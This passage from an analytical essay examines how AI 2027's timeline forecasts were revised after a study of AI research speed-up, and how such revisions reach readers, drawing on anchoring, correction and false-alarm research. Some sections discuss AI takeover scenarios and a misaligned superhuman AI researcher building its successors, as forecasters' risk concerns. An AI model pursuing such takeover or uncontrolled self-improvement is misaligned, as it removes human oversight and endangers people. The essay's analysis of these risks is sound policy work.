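His more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the forecasters are extending a curve that no longer tracks AI's progress on the work they care about. But the data cover a short period at one company. Staff may also give AI vaguer and harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even while AI became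 more useful. Naam's adjustment may not remove all of that effect.

His figures are also compatible with METR's. If AI fails often but little is lost each time, a researcher can still ask it to try ten ideas and keep the one that works, as one Anthropic researcher described doing. So the finding that AI is reliable only on short tasks does not rule out a large speed-up today. It is stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027, because a company can rely wholly on automated researchers only if they can complete long projects without someone to catch their mistakes. The step from very good assistants to full replacement may therefore take longer than the speed-up alone suggests.

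Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend money on other things. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

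Public evidence since then has not settled the matter. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of models that anyone can use. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Christiano, Mowshowitz and the others who moved

Many people who study AI risk changed their forecasts after METR's study. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong and that the study made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now gives companies about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year.

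Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, went furthest. Speaking for himself in three days of talks and a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that very rapid progress could come soon and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The magazine describes an overthrow by May as an outlier view even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such dangers are more likely years away.

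thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events, when it is only one possibility. For planning, the difference between his view and the authors' is small. A government that would prepare for a 55% chance of automated AI research within 14 months should also prepare for a 40% chance.

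The number of forecasters who moved their dates doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, because they read the same study, largely about one company, and many of them know each other well (Christiano and Cotra are married). If METR misjudged what it saw, they are all wrong for the same reason. An outsider would learn more from a similar study inside OpenAI or Google than from ten more forecasters' reactions to this one.

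### A pause first, then an agreement

Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. If companies will not stop entirely, they want them to at least slow down substantially. They argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would leave people in a very bad position. They also expect that if a company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights.

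Their goal has not changed since July, and they still point readers to *AI 2040: Plan A* for the international agreement. The goal is now more urgent because Plan A's new American government would act about two years after the SAR they now expect, and the monitoring hardware might also come too late.

They have also changed the order of steps. In August they still disagreed about whether to impose strict American limits immediately, and Plan A began with a deal with China. Now they want companies to stop first, because a pause needs no new hardware or treaty. They estimated in August that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so a pause would have to produce an agreement, or at least an alignment breakthrough, within that time.

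Anthropic had promised to have strong protection against theft and close monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI doubled its rate of progress. In August it reported a speed-up of less than 2, and Rodriguez says METR calculated 1.97, just under that mark, from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a later filing for its share sale, Anthropic confirmed that it had now crossed the threshold and said it was evaluating the implications. Dean had estimated that the strongest security takes about a year to build even with government help, so a company would need to start well before it reaches the threshold to have that security ready in time.

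On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require such a wait of every leading company, for 60 to 90 days. The rule resembles one that the AI Futures Project proposed in August, but with a shorter wait than the project's nine months.

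Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this expects too much of good management, and considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when training begins, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

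The forecast dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The six-week delay at one company probably doesn't qualify, but a 90-day wait imposed on every leading company after each new model might.

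## How to revise a scenario whose date readers remember

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, but by November 2026 he again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. The title of *AI 2027* never changed, and it now matches the forecast again mostly by luck. Nobody could have counted on that a year earlier, when officials and newspapers were treating the later dates as a retraction.

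### Who would have met the corrections

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, most of them presumably once. The authors left the story as it was and put their corrections around it or somewhere else:

| What the authors did | Date | Who would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| First footnote, on mode and median | April 2025 | Readers who open footnotes |
| Notice in the foreword | 22 November 2025 | New readers and anyone who came back |
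| Interactive model | December 2025 | People who followed a link |
| Post correcting press errors | January 2026 | Subscribers, and the publications the authors wrote to |
| Gradings of the story | February and August 2026 | Subscribers |
| Forecast updates | April, August and November 2026 | Subscribers, and in November also newspaper readers |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | A new audience, and anyone who saw the link on the old page |

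None of these steps reliably reaches someone who read the scenario in spring 2025 and then stopped following it. Only the press could reach those readers, and its coverage in January 2026 explained the revision badly.

The notice in the foreword is the best placed of them, because a new reader sees it before the story begins. But it gives a year only for the mode. It describes the medians as "somewhat longer", the same phrase as in the original footnote that thezvi reprints, and links that phrase to a general web page about skewed histograms. Another link offers the authors' latest forecasts, but in September 2026 it still led to one dated 26 January. The authors had since published forecasts with earlier dates, in April and again in August. A reader who followed the link would have read that Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029, when his median was by then November 2027.

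The AI Futures Project's blog is better maintained. Within weeks of announcing its new model in December 2025, the group added a clarification to the announcement, and its January post on the press errors now opens with a pointer to the April update. Readers who find an old forecast through a search engine can at least find a newer one.

The gradings are the most original of the corrections. In February, the AI Futures Project stretched the rest of the story to match events, which produced a new date without a rewrite. Anyone with the original can do the same by comparing its predictions with events. For example, by the end of 2026 in the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast.

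One reader wanted the authors to go further and rename the scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027", expecting that people would otherwise notice the new dates late and conclude that the authors were changing their predictions after the fact. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought a new name was a drastic way to repeat something they had said from the start. He allowed that they might have to do it anyway. He has also said that, of his own three favourite titles, only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better in hindsight. The other two, *What 2027 Looks Like* and *Crunchtime 2027*, had the same problem as the chosen title.

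In 2025, Kokotajlo promised a second scenario, as big as the first, called "AI 2032" and built around Lifland's median. (A commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* also mentions the plan.) He wanted several large scenarios online at once, because revising a single one to keep up with the forecasts would be too much work. The next large scenario was *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The nearest thing to the promised forecast is Dean's 2032 story, which he wrote in three days. The title "AI 2040" may have added to casual readers' confusion, because someone who sees it at the top of a page called "AI 2027" could easily think the forecast has been postponed by 13 years.

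In November, Lifland and colleagues subtitled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text beneath is more careful, giving odds and the condition that nobody deliberately slows down. Mother Jones quoted a similar remark by Kokotajlo, with neither the odds nor the condition. The update again put a bare year in the headline and the qualifications underneath, and many people will remember the headline if 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher.

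### Why a first date sticks

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the classic experiment on how an initial number influences later estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying for accurate answers did not remove the effect. They called this effect anchoring and explained that people start from the number they have and adjust too little.

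A forecaster's date should anchor people more strongly than a number from a wheel does, because the date carries information. A reader told in January 2026 that the median was now 2030 would probably have started from 2027 and moved part of the way to 2030. This is an inference, since the wheel experiment involved no forecasts or revisions.

*AI 2027* is also a story, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll found the same effect with a college football team's coming season. In a 1982 door-to-door study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some householders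 about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The effect apparently depends on how easily people can picture the event, and Scott Alexander's job on *AI 2027* was to make the scenario easy to picture.

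Experts, too, can find an outcome more believable when added detail gives it a cause. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked other forecasters for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. Both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone.

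These experiments are mostly small and old, and none measured beliefs months later. But they suggest that a reader who has imagined 2027 month by month will keep that picture even after the forecast date changes to 2030.

### What survives a correction

Psychologists who study corrections usually give people a false statement and then withdraw it. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, but many still blamed the paint and gas for the thick smoke or the explosions. They did so less often when the correction also supplied another cause for the fire.

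The average effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 such studies, with 6,527 participants. It found that misinformation kept some influence after a correction, but the average correlation was only −0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim many times, and when a long time had passed. All four conditions apply to *AI 2027*.

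Stories may be harder to take back. Melanie Green and John Donahue (2011) had people read a story presented as journalism, then told some of them it was false. Those who learned that the writer had deceived them thought less of the writer, but the story had still changed their attitudes.

All of this research treats any remaining influence as a failure. That standard doesn't fit a revised forecast, because revising a forecast doesn't mean it was false. When Lifland spoke to AXRP in 2026, before that year's updates, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2030, but he still gave a 20% chance of its arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland added that the most likely year, for both of them, was still around 2028 or 2029. A reader who went on thinking about 2027 after the revision was therefore partly right. The correction had to lower confidence in the date without removing it, which takes more care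 than telling people that a closet was empty. Readers can wrongly keep 2027 as a certainty or dismiss it altogether, and the press episode suggests that dismissal is at least as common.

### Crying wolf

It is unclear whether people will stop listening if 2027 passes quietly. The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that a tornado killed 12–29% more people where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. By contrast, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that residents did not know how often their local warnings were false, and that the true rate did not predict whether they took shelter.

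The two findings can both be true, because one is based on deaths and the other on self-reports, but together they don't justify much confidence in a strong cry-wolf effect. An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) is more useful to a forecaster. Participants played officials who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference to how often participants followed the advice. When the computer also gave the probability of frost, they followed its advice more often and made better decisions.

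Tornado warnings come many times a year, and people soon learn whether they were right. Readers of an AGI forecast have one scenario, one famous year and no track record to average over, so a single miss could count for more than a false tornado warning does. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 hasn't raised a false alarm if AGI doesn't arrive by then, but whether readers give credit for that depends on whether they heard the 20%.

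### Do dates change what people want done?

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether AI timelines affect opinion. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) by which experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, and the fourth read the same text with no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry, and judged policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

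The dates hardly mattered. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read any date expected automation somewhat sooner, but their support for the policies was essentially unchanged. Only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry about losing a job by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than 2026. (The university's summary also claims that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with this.)

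If the result carries over, *AI 2027* and its critics both overrate how much the year matters. Moving it from 2027 to 2030 would neither frighten nor calm the public much. There are good reasons for caution, though. The groups had only about 610 people each, so the experiment could have missed small effects. It concerned jobs and welfare, not extinction or treaties with China. Each participant read a short paragraph with only one date, so the experiment did not test how people react when the same forecaster changes his mind. And *AI 2027* had its political effect through a few officials who read it closely, and one of them, Krishnan, did react to the change of date.

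### RCP8.5 and *The Limits to Growth*

Climate scientists have dealt with a misread scenario for longer. In 2011 they published four greenhouse gas pathways as common inputs for climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it implies in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It was the only one modellers built without any climate policy, so many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual" and read it as the likely future.

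Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that the RCP8.5 emissions pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it required coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, well below the roughly 5°C usually associated with RCP8.5. In 2021, about ten years after people began misreading the pathway as a likely future, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

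The name of the emissions pathway RCP8.5 contains no year and no claim about likelihood, but readers treated the pathway as likely anyway. That counts against the idea that a neutral title would have stopped readers from doing the same with *AI 2027*. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 on the grounds that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it. But the four RCP pathways lie close together in their early years, so the match could not show which one the world would follow later. Grading *AI 2027* against the events of 2025 has the same weakness, because its story departs from ordinary trends only in 2027.

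*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, is closer to *AI 2027* in fame. It used a computer model of the world economy to produce 12 scenarios. In the one without major policy changes, industry and population grow into the 21st century and then decline. The book warned readers not to treat the curves as exact predictions. A table also showed how long known reserves of various materials would last. For oil, the figures were 31 years at constant use, 20 years if use kept growing, and 50 years if use kept growing but there was five times as much oil as the known reserves.

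The date that people remembered from *The Limits to Growth* (1972) wasn't in its scenarios. Critics took the shortest number they could find, 20 years, added it to 1972, and announced that the book had predicted the end of oil by 1992. Ugo Bardi's *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011) traces the spread of this story to a 1989 Forbes article. The story persisted despite whole-book updates in 1992 and 2004, and despite Graham Turner's finding in 2008 that 30 years of data had followed the book's scenario without policy changes fairly well.

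Both precedents suggest that an update mostly reaches people who already follow the subject. The older works had an advantage over *AI 2027* because their worst events lay decades ahead, so nobody could say that the main date had passed.

### Practices, and what each would cost

No experiment has tested how to revise an AI scenario, so the suggestions below are inferences from the evidence above and from what happened to *AI 2027*.

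The easiest revision is to print the most likely year, the median and a range together wherever the famous date appears. For Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, most of this fits on one line: automated coder 50% likely by November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030, if nobody slows development. Adding the most likely year would take three more words. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that people can use such numbers. The headline would be duller, though, and some readers will still pick out the earliest date. A phrase can help those who won't read three numbers. AI 2027 should have put under its title the one Astral Codex Ten suggested at the launch, "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a scenario with about a one-in-five chance of coming so soon.

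A public figure can do much the same in speech. Forethought quotes two statements by Dario Amodei from early 2025. In January he said that AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called those years possible and said such AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. The second statement gives listeners a later date to refer to once 2027 ends, though it still has no middle date.

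Authors can also tie events to capabilities instead of months. In *AI 2027*, for example, the committee could vote seven months after the superhuman coder arrives, whenever that is. The story would then not have needed rewriting each time the forecast dates changed after 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from such conditions, one of which is that AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. But a story without months can't be graded, and the gradings were among the best things the *AI 2027* authors did. It also hides the link between date and speed, since a later takeoff is probably slower. Authors can address both problems by keeping a schedule of dates on a separate page, which they can replace without changing the story.

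A harder practice is to state beforehand which advice would change, and at what date. An author who recommends that America slow down alone could add that the advice lapses if America no longer leads. Officials would then know what to do with a new median forecast, and critics could not claim that a three-year delay had refuted everything. This practice would also have drawn attention away from the timelines model. One AI 2027 author has said that the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that he was surprised how much of the serious criticism went to it. The drawback is political, since opponents can quote the conditions and a government may wait for the date when the advice no longer applies.

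Dated versions are worth keeping because they let people check who believed what, and when. The AI Futures Project already puts a date in the address of each saved forecast, but the notice on the front page went stale because it linked to one of those saved versions. A link labelled "latest" should lead to a page that always shows the newest forecast and lists the older ones below it, which takes little work beyond remembering to update it.

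Announcing moves in both directions with equal prominence matters more than it may seem, because readers look for a trend. Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found in 2015 that people who learn that experts have raised a probability expect them to raise it again. In a sound forecast, the next move should be unpredictable on average. But it need not be equally likely to go either way. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. There is a 20% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 65%, and an 80% chance that it will lower it to 15%. The average is

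0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%,

so the forecaster is consistent. Yet four times out of five, the next announcement moves the date later. A run of small delays followed by one large jump forward is therefore what an honest forecaster might well produce, and it looks a good deal like Kokotajlo's record. This is a partial answer to the reader of Zvi's newsletter who complained that every revision went the same way. It doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, since Kokotajlo's model had given the speed-up of November 2026 a chance of less than 4%.

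Changes in the forecast would be easier to follow if each update gave the probability for one fixed date, such as the end of 2027, instead of a median that moves between years. A regular timetable would also help. In April 2026, AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates and subtitled that month's "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The next one slipped to the middle of August, partly because the forecasters were busy finishing *AI 2040: Plan A*. A timetable takes up working time and makes urgent news look routine. In November the forecasters published an update before the quarter ended. thezvi thought that many of those who changed their forecasts then should have done so months earlier, which is an argument for more frequent updates rather than more prominent ones.

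The most laborious option is to write a second full story in which AI arrives later. If imagining a future makes it seem more likely, readers who have imagined only one will overrate it, and a notice in a foreword can't give them a second one to imagine. But in three preregistered experiments by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2020), with 2,279 participants in total, corrections told as stories worked no better than plain ones with the same information. A second scenario would therefore be worth writing only if it showed what is different in 2032, such as who makes the chips, rather than just being vivid.

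The first scenario took more than a year of work. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It removed those that were implausible, inconsistent or of little use to policymakers, such as the 128 that combine an arms race with no automated AI research, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Readers are unlikely to mistake ten scenarios for a prophecy, but few will remember that many. Two scenarios, with different years in their titles and a link from each to the other, might be as many as a busy official will read.
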